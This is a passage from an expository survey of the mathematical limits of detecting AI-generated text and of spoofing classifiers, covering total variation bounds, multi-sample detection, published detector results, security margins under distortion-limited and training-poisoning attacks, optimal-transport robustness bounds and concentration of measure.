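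If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's area under the ROC curve is at most 0.595, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts catches at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Even the best detector may fall well short of these limits. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that it reaches the bound when the machine, with probability TV, writes something no person would write. Other pairs of sources are harder to separate. Suppose the person is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 and the machine is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, so that TV is again 0.1. The best detector's area is then 0.55. To keep false alarms at 1%, the verifier can flag only one head in fifty, which catches 1.2% of forgeries, compared with the limit of 11%.

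### Many texts from one writer

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a defender often has more than one text. Someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent draws from M or from H, detection becomes reliable for any TV above zero, given enough posts.

By the definition of TV, there is a set of texts that the machine produces with probability p + TV and people produce with probability p. The defender counts how many of the n posts fall in this set and flags the account if the share exceeds p + TV/2. A standard bound on sums of independent variables limits each error probability to e^(−n·TV²/2), so the number of posts needed is of order 1/TV². With TV = 0.1, about 920 posts are enough to reduce both errors to 1%. If people never write texts in this set, 44 posts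 are enough. The published formula gives 530 posts for an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but its derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the ROC bound, which the coin example disproves. This error doesn't affect the order 1/TV².

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried this on real text. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its area under the ROC curve from 0.73 to 0.97. If 0.73 had been the best possible area for one text, two independent texts could have raised it to at most 0.96, so the one-text classifier must have missed some of the evidence in the text.

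### One long text, or one busy account

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable, because sentences in a document depend on each other and a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. Dependence within a single long text hinders detection less than this suggests. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) treats each word as an observation. If the false-alarm rate is fixed, the probability of missing a machine text of n words falls roughly as e^(−nD). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per word, which is the average over human text of the logarithm of the next word's probability under H divided by its probability under M.

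A similar result holds for dependent words if the language is ergodic, meaning that averages over one long text approach averages over the whole language. D then measures how much evidence each word adds to that from the words before it. If D were 0.01, a 500-word text would reduce the miss rate by a factor of about 150. D is also the part of a model's prediction error on human text that better training could remove, so halving it doubles the length of text the defender needs.

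The defender rarely knows both distributions, however. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) need only the model's distribution. They proved, without assuming ergodicity, that a long text from a given model must be about as improbable under that model, on average per word, as the model's own probabilities predict. A long text that fails this check almost certainly did not come from that model. A text that passes may still be human, so the theorem limits missed machine texts but not false accusations. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses a central limit theorem to derive error guarantees for a single text. The theorem lets each word depend on all earlier ones, under conditions on the variance of the detector's score.

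Posts from one account are a harder case, because they share an author. Suppose that half of all people have a habit that shows in every post, and that 60% of machine accounts have it. If nothing else differs, the TV is 0.1 for one post and still 0.1 for a thousand, because the first post already shows whether the account has the habit. The theorem requires each post to be an independent draw from human writing as a whole, as if a new person wrote each one. Posts from one account don't meet that requirement, though they may well be independent once the writer is fixed.

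Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to texts that depend on each other within groups, such as posts on one topic, but the derivation works only for weak dependence. With TV = 0.1 and groups of ten posts, the dependence must stay below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that, the formula gives no guarantee for any number of posts. If a person writes half of an account's posts, the TV per post halves and the number of posts needed quadruples.

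### Writers who differ from one another

The ROC bound and the multi-sample reply both treat H as a single known distribution. A teacher with one essay does not know how its supposed author normally writes, and some students write more like a machine than others. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, therefore applied the TV inequality to each writer separately. If a person's own writing is within a distance δ of the machine's, a detector that catches a share β of machine texts must flag at least β − δ of that person's honest texts. Averaged over all writers,

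false-alarm rate ≥ (share of writers within δ of the machine) × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of the machine, and the detector catches 80% of machine essays. It must then flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students. Among 10,000 honest essays from the whole university, that is at least 750 false accusations. If the university instead caps every student's false-alarm rate at 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

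The 6% limit applies to every essay, including essays by students who write nothing like a machine, because a defender who can't tell the groups apart has to use one rule for all. A defender who knew each student's group could use a lenient rule for the 10% who write like a machine and a stricter one for everyone else. If the stricter rule caught 80% of machine essays, and those essays were spread evenly across students, the overall catch rate would be about 73%. Students in the small group could still submit machine text with little risk.

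Garland chose these numbers to produce error rates like those in published tests. Nobody has measured how many students write that much like a machine, or how similar their writing is to a machine's.

### What is known about the distance

The same is true of TV in general. Calculating it requires the probability of every possible text under both sources, and Sadasivan and colleagues call estimating it from samples extremely challenging. Instead, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group's label, and compared web text with the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The measured distance was smaller for larger GPT-2 models. But merging words can reduce TV and never increase it, so the true distance may have been far larger and may not have followed the same trend.

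Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that M can approach H arbitrarily closely unless the model's developer adds a watermark to keep them apart. But M may not approach H, because a developer who wants a useful writing assistant may prefer one that writes better than most people. Chakraborty and colleagues note that such text is easier to detect. A theorem about the limit as TV goes to zero therefore gives no error rate for current models.

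A detector that works sets a minimum for TV, as the bank's face check did. One that fails proves very little, because another may succeed on the same texts. On one set of news texts in *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, the average area ranged from 0.40 for one method to 0.97 for another.

### Measured performance

The best recent detectors do much better than the impossibility argument might suggest. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers asked for a verdict, each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.) For these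 collections, TV must be about 0.97 or more, so the ROC bound barely limits detection. Even at 0.97, it allows an area of 0.9995.

The same catch rate of 97% and false-alarm rate of 0.01% limit how many writers can resemble a machine. By Garland's inequality, at most about one human text in 9,000 came from a writer within 0.05 of the machine, compared with one in ten in the example. This number is imprecise because it rests on a single false alarm, and the collections may contain few of the writers most at risk.

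The models did worse on texts that a person had drafted and a machine had rewritten or polished. In a smaller sample, the leading models recognized 77% to 81% of these, although some of the edits had changed only about 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues also tested the models on news articles published after the models' release. Gemini flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram had classified as human, but some of those may have been machine-written.

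Detectors can make far more errors outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labeled examples, caught only 15% of machine texts in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a public detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.292, so it usually gave the human text the more machine-like score. Reversing its scores would give an area of 0.708, which the ROC bound allows only if TV is at least 0.24, so the two kinds of text do differ.

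The choice of product and settings matters in English too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which freely available detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. Only one commercial detector still worked when false alarms had to stay below 0.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the false-alarm rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

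### False accusations and what to do about them

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment comes from Liang and colleagues, who in 2023 ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. According to Schnell, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays on average. Garland takes this as a sign that many such writers produce text close to machine output, but poor detectors would produce the same result. Schnell contrasts this with a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. On that test, at least, a high false-alarm rate would have been due to a poor detector. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems that still labeled English learners' writing as machine-written more often.

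A university can measure false alarms without knowing TV. Garland recommends running a detector on confirmed human texts from each group of students and each type of assignment, and using it only where it passes. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the university needs about 3,000 texts from that group with no false alarms.

If a group's writing really overlaps with the machine's, no adjustment of the detector will help, and the university needs other evidence, such as drafts or earlier supervised work. Earlier work helps only if the student's style differs from the machine's. An examiner can also question the student about the essay. Schnell describes this as designing a better experiment, since the examiner can choose each question to make a person's answers and a machine's differ as much as possible. Supervision matters too, because a student who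 can consult a model during the questioning can pass on its answers.

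## Attackers who may alter an input only by a limited amount

A student can edit a machine-written essay before handing it in, but heavy editing takes time and may spoil the argument. Many attackers face a similar limit because they want to keep most of the original input intact. For example, someone hiding which camera took a photograph still wants the picture to look right. The distortion budget expresses this limit as a number.

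Researchers in signal processing and machine learning have separately worked out how much an attacker must be allowed to alter an input for a spoof to succeed. In both fields the answer is an optimal transport cost, the least total cost of moving the probability in one distribution so that it matches another.

### The source identification game

*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) models the problem as a game over long sequences. A genuine source X and the attacker's source Y emit independent symbols from a finite alphabet, with probabilities P_X and P_Y. The attacker receives n symbols from Y and edits them to pass as symbols from X, changing them by at most L per symbol on average. The defender sees the edited sequence and accepts or rejects it.

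The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs, not at the order. It must also keep its false rejection rate below 2^(−λn) for some positive number λ, so that false rejections become exponentially rare as the sequence grows. To compare the observed frequencies P with P_X, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖P_X) = the sum over all symbols a of P(a) × log₂(P(a)/P_X(a))

which is zero only when the two are equal. The divergence matters here because the genuine source produces the frequencies P with a probability of at most 2^(−nD), and this bound is nearly exact for long sequences. For a fair coin that shows 60% heads, D is about 0.029, so in 1,000 tosses this happens less than once in 500 million trials.

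The defender's best rule is to accept the sequence if D(P‖P_X) is below λ minus a small correction that vanishes as n grows. The genuine source produces frequencies with a smaller divergence so often that rejecting them would exceed the permitted false rejection rate. Accepting any others would only help the attacker. The rule is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the attacker does, and the defender does not need to know P_Y to use it.

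An attacker who expects this rule should bring the frequencies as close to P_X as the distortion limit L allows. For every pair of symbols i and j, the attacker chooses S(i, j), the share of positions at which i becomes j. The shares for each i must add up to the frequency of i in the original sequence. Turning i into j causes distortion d(i, j), and the total distortion, the sum of S(i, j) × d(i, j), may not exceed L. Among the choices of S that meet both conditions, the attacker picks the one whose resulting frequencies have the smallest divergence from P_X.

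This is a transport problem. If P_Y and P_X are two piles containing the same amount of earth, and d(i, j) is the work needed to move a unit of earth from i to j, then the earth mover's distance, EMD(P_Y, P_X), is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other.

### The security margin

As λ gets smaller, the defender accepts fewer and fewer frequencies, until only P_X itself is left in the limit. To get past such a defender, the attacker has to turn P_Y into P_X completely. If L is less than EMD(P_Y, P_X), the defender can choose a λ small enough that both error rates fall exponentially with n. If L is at least that large, no positive λ achieves this. Barni and Tondi call the threshold the security margin:

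security margin = EMD(P_Y, P_X)

For coins, if every altered toss counts as one change, the margin is the difference between the two probabilities of heads. It is 0.2 for a genuine coin at 0.5 and a forged one at 0.7. A forger who may change more than 20% of the tosses can turn enough heads into tails to beat every such defender, however long the sequence is. A forger who may change only 10% can only reduce the share of heads to about 60%. With 1,000 tosses, a defender who rejects any sequence with more than 550 heads then makes each kind of error in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

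An editing budget below the margin still helps the forger. If the forger cannot change any tosses, the probability of a false acceptance can fall by a factor of up to 2^0.126 per toss. If the forger may change 10% of the tosses, that factor is at most 2^0.033, so the defender needs about four times as many tosses for the same protection.

When all changes count equally towards the attacker's limit, the earth mover's distance equals the TV between single symbols. This limits how much a defender can gain by collecting more samples. If the attacker cannot edit, enough independent samples reveal any TV above zero. But if an automated account's posts have a TV of 0.1 from human posts, and its owner can replace slightly more than one post in ten, the owner can make their distribution match that of human posts exactly, and reading more of them won't help.

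Random noise of the same size does much less damage than an attacker. If a noisy channel flips 20% of the forged coin's tosses at random, it also turns some tails into heads, and the proportion of heads falls only from 0.7 to 0.62. The noise would have to flip half of all tosses to lower the proportion to 0.5. A defender who has tested a classifier only against random errors therefore knows little about how it will perform against deliberate ones.

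### Different ways to measure a change

The margin depends on how the budget measures change. Suppose a genuine meter shows the readings 0 to 9 equally often, while a tampered meter shows 1 to 10 equally often. If the budget limits only the number of altered readings, the attacker can match the genuine meter by replacing every 10 with a 0, which alters one reading in ten. If no reading may change by more than a fixed amount, the attacker has to lower every reading by one. A defender has to decide which limit applies to a real attacker before using the margin.

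To find the best plan, Barni and Tondi use a method that A. J. Hoffman published in 1963. It fills the lowest value of the target distribution from the lowest values of the starting distribution, then works upwards. This gives the best plan whenever the size of a change is measured by the distance moved raised to a power of 1 or more. The method takes at most as many steps as there are values in the two alphabets combined. The plan also minimizes the largest single change.

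If the cost is the squared change and the two sources have distributions of the same shape, such as two Gaussians, the margin is

(μ_X − μ_Y)² + (σ_X − σ_Y)²

where μ is a source's mean and σ its standard deviation. For Gaussians with unit variance and means of −3 and 3, the margin is 36, because the attacker has to shift every value by 6. If the budget instead caps the largest change to any single value, the margin is 6.

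### What the margin assumes

The theorem covers only defenders who ignore the order of the symbols, and who would therefore accept fifty heads followed by fifty tails. For independent symbols, however, checking the order as well wouldn't raise the threshold. The forger with the 0.7 coin can turn each head into a tail with probability 2/7, independently of the others. This produces a sequence of independent fair tosses, which no test can tell from the genuine ones. The forger changes 20% of the tosses on average, so if the budget is even slightly larger, the number of changes in a long sequence will almost always stay within it.

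The assumption that symbols are independent matters more. If a genuine source alternates strictly between heads and tails, its proportion of heads is still 0.5, and the forger could satisfy a defender who only counts heads by changing 20% of the tosses. A defender who checked the order would force the forger to change about half of them to reproduce the alternation. When genuine data have structure in time or space, as video and photographs do, a defender who uses this structure can force the attacker to change more of the input than the frequencies of single symbols suggest.

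The result also gives the rates at which errors fall as n goes to infinity, but for a short sequence the defender still has to calculate the error probabilities directly.

### Sources known only from samples

Defenders rarely know P_X exactly. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, had already studied a game in which both players know the genuine source only from training samples. For a given λ, this limited knowledge favours the attacker, because the defender has to allow for errors in its estimate and so accepts a wider range of frequencies. The attacker can imitate the same set of sources whether the players share their samples or hold independent ones.

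The 2014 paper shows that the security margin nevertheless stays the same if the number of training samples grows in proportion to n. The defender's wider range of accepted frequencies still shrinks to P_X alone as λ goes to zero. Having to learn the source makes errors fall more slowly but does not let the attacker succeed with a smaller budget.

The margin does shrink if the attacker can tamper with the training samples. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, consider an attacker who adds fake samples until they make up a share α of the total, and one who replaces a share α of the genuine samples. The defender knows α but not which samples are fake. For coins with heads probabilities p and q, the margins become

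| Attack on the training samples | Security margin | Largest useful α when \|p − q\| = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | \|p − q\| | – |
| Adding fakes | \|p − q\| − α/(1 − α) | 1/6 |
| Replacing samples | \|p − q\| − 2α | 1/10 |

At the values in the last column the margin reaches zero, and the attacker no longer has to edit the test sequence at all. (For replacement, the 2017 paper at one point gives half this value, which does not agree with its own general formula.)

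Suppose a defender collects 500 tosses of a fair coin, 250 of them heads, and an attacker adds 100 fake heads. The defender sees 350 heads in 600 tosses and knows that 100 tosses are fake, but not which ones. If the fakes were all tails, the genuine tosses would include 350 heads in 500, or 70%, so the defender can't safely reject a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The attacker benefits both from the fake heads and from the defender's uncertainty about which tosses are fake.

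With replacement, each of these two effects has size α, so the formula has a factor of 2. A defender who starts with a margin of 0.2 and wants to keep at least half of it can tolerate 5% replaced samples or 9% added ones. The defender therefore needs to control who contributes to the training data as carefully as they design the test.

### The least error on a single input

Often a classifier has to decide on a single input, such as one photograph, without a long sequence to average over. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the smallest error rate that any classifier can achieve in this case. The paper assumes two equally likely classes and an attacker who may move an input x to any point in a reachable set N(x), for example all points within a distance β. The attacker knows the classifier and moves each input to cause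 an error if possible.

Now pair the inputs of one class with those of the other. A pair costs 0 if the two reachable sets have a point in common and 1 if they do not. Let C be the least average cost over all ways of pairing up the two distributions. The theorem is that

least possible error = ½(1 − C)

The easier half of the proof gives a lower bound on the classifier's error. If the reachable sets of two inputs from different classes overlap, the attacker can move both inputs to the same point. The classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right. If a share 1 − C of the pairs in a pairing can be moved together this way, the error is at least half that share. The harder half shows that some classifier's error is no higher than the largest lower bound any pairing gives. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of the whole result in *Adversarial risk via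 optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

If the attacker's budget is zero, the reachable sets of two inputs overlap only when the inputs are identical. C is then the total variation distance (TV) between the classes, and the theorem reduces to the formula for the best possible accuracy, ½ + TV/2. With a larger budget, more pairs of reachable sets overlap, so C falls and the lowest possible error rises.

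### Computing the bound by matching

For a finite set of examples, a computer can find C by matching. With k examples of each class, it measures all k × k distances between the classes and marks every pair at most 2β apart, since two such examples can meet at the same point if each moves by up to β. It then finds the largest set of marked pairs in which no example appears twice. If that set has r pairs, the lowest possible error on these examples is r/(2k).

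For example, suppose one class consists of the points 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the other consists of 2, 4 and 9, and the attacker can move each point by at most 1. The pairs of points from opposite classes within a distance of 2 are (0, 2), (1, 2) and (5, 4). A matching can use the point 2 only once, so the largest matching has two pairs and the least error is 2/6, or one third. A classifier that assigns everything up to 7 to the first class achieves this. It gets 2 and 4 wrong but classifies the other four points correctly wherever the attacker moves them.

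This method needs no trained classifier and no assumption about the shape of the distributions. A defender can use it before building anything, to check whether the features they plan to measure could withstand a given attack budget. If the least possible error is too high, the defender needs different features or a way to reduce the attacker's budget.

### Two Gaussian classes

For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the bound has an exact formula. Suppose the attacker's inputs have mean −3, genuine inputs have mean 3, and both have unit variance. If the attacker may move inputs of both classes by up to β, the best attack shifts each class towards zero by β. The shifted classes are Gaussians with means −(3 − β) and 3 − β, and the best classifier puts its threshold at zero. Its error is Q(3 − β), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

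Bhagoji and colleagues let the attacker alter both classes, as is usual in research on adversarial examples, where any error counts as a success. A spoofer normally alters only one class. The thief with a silicone mask can improve the mask but can't change what the customer looks like. The cost function should therefore assign 0 to a pair only if the attacker can make the spoof match the genuine input. The best attack then shifts the spoofs by β and leaves the genuine inputs alone, so the distance between the means falls from 6 to 6 − β. The defender moves its threshold to β/2, halfway between the new means, and the lowest possible error is Q(3 − β/2).

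| Budget β | Least error, both classes altered | Least error, only spoofs altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |

A spoofer therefore needs twice the budget for the same effect, and the classifier becomes useless at a budget of 6 instead of 3. The security margin for a cap on the largest change is also 6. A published bound for two altered classes understates a spoof detector's strength, unless the attacker can also interfere with genuine inputs.

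For a single input, the error rises smoothly with the budget. The margin becomes a sharp threshold only when the defender sees many inputs. If a spoofer may alter each input by up to 4, the least error is 15.9% on one input but 0.08% on ten independent inputs from the same source. At a budget of 6, the least error is 50% for any number of inputs.

Pydi and Jog prove in general that an attacker can do more when the limit applies to the average change than when the same limit applies to every change. With an average of 3, the attacker can shift half of the spoofs by the full 6 and leave the rest alone. Half of the spoofs then look exactly like genuine inputs, and the classifier's lowest possible error is at least 25%, compared with 6.7% when every change is limited to 3. A few large changes may be easier for a person to notice, but the low average doesn't help a classifier that judges each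 input separately.

### Weak evidence under attack

The amount by which an attacker may alter an input can affect which measurements a classifier should use when it combines many of them. Bhagoji and colleagues show that an attacker who may change every measurement by up to β can make a measurement useless if its class means lie on either side of zero, each less than β away. If the means are farther from zero, the attacker can only move each one closer by β.

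Take one strong measurement with means of ±3 and a hundred weak ones with means of ±0.3, all independent with unit variance. A classifier that weighs them all in the best way has an error of about 0.001% when nobody interferes. If the attacker may alter each measurement of either class by 0.3, that classifier's error rises to 2.8%, because the hundred small changes add up. A classifier that ignores the weak measurements does much better under attack, with an error of 0.35%, but is worse without one, at 0.13%. The defender has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on how often it expects attacks. (Large numbers of measurements also cause trouble for purely geometric reasons, which need a separate treatment.)

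### Results on images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching method to three collections of small images that were standard tests at the time: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs). From each collection, they took 2,000 training images from each of the two classes numbered 3 and 7. They compared the lowest possible error with the error of neural networks trained on altered images, a method called adversarial training.

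Without an attacker, the networks were right 99.9% of the time on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, they did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Training failed completely when the budget, measured as the straight-line distance between images, exceeded 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The gap was widest for CIFAR-10, even though its two classes were the best separated of the three and an attacker would have needed a much larger budget there to reduce every classifier to guessing.

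These results date from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how well current networks perform. They show that, at least among the images tested, overlap between the classes did not cause the networks' weakness on photographs. The true gap may have been wider than measured, because a stronger attack might have fooled the networks more often.

However, the bound can be too optimistic for the defender. With only 2,000 images per class, an image may have no close neighbour in the other class, even if such neighbours exist among all possible images. On average, the minimum error calculated from a sample is no higher than the minimum for the whole population. A high value is therefore bad news for the defender, but a value near zero may only mean that the sample was too small.

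### More classes and better estimates

With more than two classes, considering pairs of classes is not enough, because the attacker may be able to move inputs from three or more classes to the same point. Earlier researchers extended the transport bound to this case for the error rate. Most networks, however, learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives exact lower bounds for this loss and several others.

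For a finite set of examples, their bound is the solution of a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably. The problem grows quickly with the number of classes because it has a constraint for every group of classes that might meet. Leaving out the larger groups gives a somewhat weaker bound that still holds. The solution also yields the best possible classifier, so a developer can compare a trained network with it using the same loss as in training.

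Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, ask how far a bound calculated from a sample can be from the true one. A hard limit on distance makes this difficult to answer. In their example, three equally common classes each consist of a single point, and a budget of 1 is just enough for the attacker to move all three to the same place. The classifier can then only guess, so its least error is 2/3. If one point is even slightly further away, the attacker can no longer move it to that place, and the least error drops straight to 1/3, although no sample of ordinary measurements could distinguish the two cases.

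Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit on how far an attacker can alter an input with a penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the change. Under certain conditions on the data, the bound calculated from n samples then follows a normal distribution around its average, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. This lets a defender state how much the bound would vary from one sample to the next, but its average may still differ from the true value. To remove this bias, they add random noise to the inputs, but the resulting bound applies to the noisy data instead of the original problem.

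They also bound how much a classifier loses by learning from n samples instead of the true distribution. When the data have d ≥ 3 dimensions, this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many samples. The bound shrinks faster if the data effectively vary in fewer than d directions. It is an upper limit, so a real classifier may need far fewer samples.

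### Changing a sample after seeing it

Some attackers want to change as much as possible without getting caught, such as someone who tampers with a file of laboratory measurements and wants as many as possible to be wrong while the file as a whole still looks genuine. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, found the exact limit for one such attack. The genuine data are n independent observations from a standard normal distribution. After seeing them all, the attacker may raise or lower each one by a fixed amount a, or leave it unchanged. The defender knows a but sees only the altered list.

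To stay hidden, the attacker has to leave a certain share of the observations unchanged, which for large n is

G(a) = (4/π) × [e^(−π²/2a²) − (1/3)e^(−9π²/2a²) + (1/5)e^(−25π²/2a²) − …]

A simple test detects the attack almost every time if the attacker leaves fewer than this number of observations unchanged, but no test does noticeably better than guessing if the attacker leaves slightly more. The attacker can therefore shift about 99% of the observations by one standard deviation, 63% by two, or 27% by three.

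The defender's test divides the number line into alternating black and white strips of width a, with a black strip centered on zero. A shift by a in either direction moves an observation to a strip of the other color. With a = 2, a genuine sample of 100 has about 69 observations in black strips and 31 in white ones. The attacker can move all 31 white observations to black strips, but must then move 31 black ones to white strips to keep the counts the same. The attacker can therefore change at most 62 observations, or 63 without rounding the counts.

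To show that the attacker can reach this limit, Smirnov constructs a rule that moves each observation up, down or not at all, with probabilities that depend on its value. He chooses the probabilities so that the results are again independent and follow the standard normal distribution exactly. Observations further than a/2 from zero always move. As with the replay of leaked samples, the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's test.

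The attack works only because the attacker sees the data first. Suppose the attacker must shift each of 10,000 observations by half a standard deviation. Choosing the directions in advance raises the average squared value from 1 to about 1.25, nearly 18 standard deviations above what chance would produce. But an attacker who sees the observations can choose the directions so that even the best test is less than 0.01 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

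If the budget limits only the total squared change, the attack is even simpler. The normal distribution is symmetric, so an attacker can reverse the sign of every observation, and the result is as likely as the original. More generally, the attacker can treat the list as a single point in n-dimensional space and rotate it about the origin. With 100 observations, this allows a typical change of 1.5 standard deviations per observation with almost no risk of detection.

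To stay undetected, such an attacker must keep the overall statistics, such as the average and spread, as they would be in a genuine list, so a researcher who needs only those loses little. The attack damages individual entries, for example which patient had which result. A defender who suspects this kind of tampering should therefore check some entries one by one. If the attacker has shifted 63% of the measurements and the defender holds secure copies of ten chosen at random, the probability that all ten still match is about one in 20,000.

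## How the number of dimensions affects spoofing

The distortion budget needed for a spoof depends on how far a typical input lies from one that the classifier gets wrong. That distance can be short when an input consists of many numbers. A color photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In 2018, four groups of researchers used the geometry of such spaces to prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, small changes can fool every classifier. Later measurements suggest that real images do not fit these assumptions well enough for the theorems to explain why classifiers fail.

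### Concentration of measure

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere plus a strip of width 0.1 south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the same region covers more than 99%, because almost every point is close to the equator. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates, the typical size of each is about 1/√1000, or 0.03. A point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates, wherever one puts the poles, so it is typically about 0.03 too.

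A theorem called an isoperimetric inequality shows that if a set covers half of the sphere, at least as much of the sphere lies within a given distance of it as lies within that distance of a hemisphere. More than 99% of the 1,000-dimensional sphere therefore lies in or within 0.1 of any such set, however irregular. In many dimensions, almost every point lies near any set that is not tiny, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure.

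A classifier's errors can form such a set. If they do, most inputs it classifies correctly lie close to one it misclassifies, so an attacker needs only a small change to cause an error.

### What a 1% error rate implies

The distances are easiest to calculate when an input is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. Suppose the classifier gets a share p of these inputs wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of inputs within a distance ε of an error is at least

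Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share is exactly this if the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape has at least as many inputs near it.

For p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These bounds do not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the length of a typical input does, and is about √n. A change of 2.33 is larger than most inputs in one dimension, but in 3,072 dimensions it is only about 4% of a typical input's length, which is 55.

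Making the classifier more accurate increases the distance very slowly.

| Error rate | Distance within which at least half of inputs have an error | Share of typical length, 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% |

As with the coins, random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size. Noise with a total length of about 2.33 spreads over all 3,072 directions. If the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, it moves an input about 0.04 towards them, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.01%. An attacker who knows the right direction can move the input the full 2.33 towards the errors.

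The formula works for any region of inputs, so a defender can apply it to spoofs alone. If the attacker's unaltered inputs follow this normal distribution and the attacker has a budget of 2.33, the classifier must accept fewer than one unaltered input in about 14,000 to keep the acceptance rate for altered ones below 7%, NIST's target for prepared spoofs. If the budget is 10% of the typical length, it must accept fewer than about one in a trillion. Extra dimensions help the attacker here because small changes add up over all coordinates, whereas they helped the defender in the Gaussian authentication game because the attacker's small mistakes added up.

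### The inevitability theorems

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyze completely. Each input lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Measuring the distance from the center always gives the right answer. The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it then made no errors on 20 million random ones. But when they searched for errors on the inner sphere, starting from random points and staying on the sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

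Their theorem limits the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. For a network with accuracy p on that sphere, the average distance is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, which is about 0.23 when the error rate is one in ten million and n = 500. The researchers trained 60 networks of three different designs, and the distance was close to the largest possible in every case where they could measure the error rate.

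The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero. A network whose design suited the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. A network of the same design trained on a million points had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result from spheres to every distribution with concentration of measure. Their proof assumes that, for any set with at least half of the probability, all but a share α of inputs lie within a distance b of the set. It also assumes that the classifier's error rate is more than α.

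1. Assume that no more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The remaining inputs make up at least half of the probability, so all but a share α of inputs lie within b of them.
2. The errors make up more than α, so at least one error lies within b of one of the remaining inputs. But those inputs are by definition farther than b from every error, which is a contradiction.
3. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within b of an error. Applying the assumption again to this half shows that all but a share α lie within 2b.

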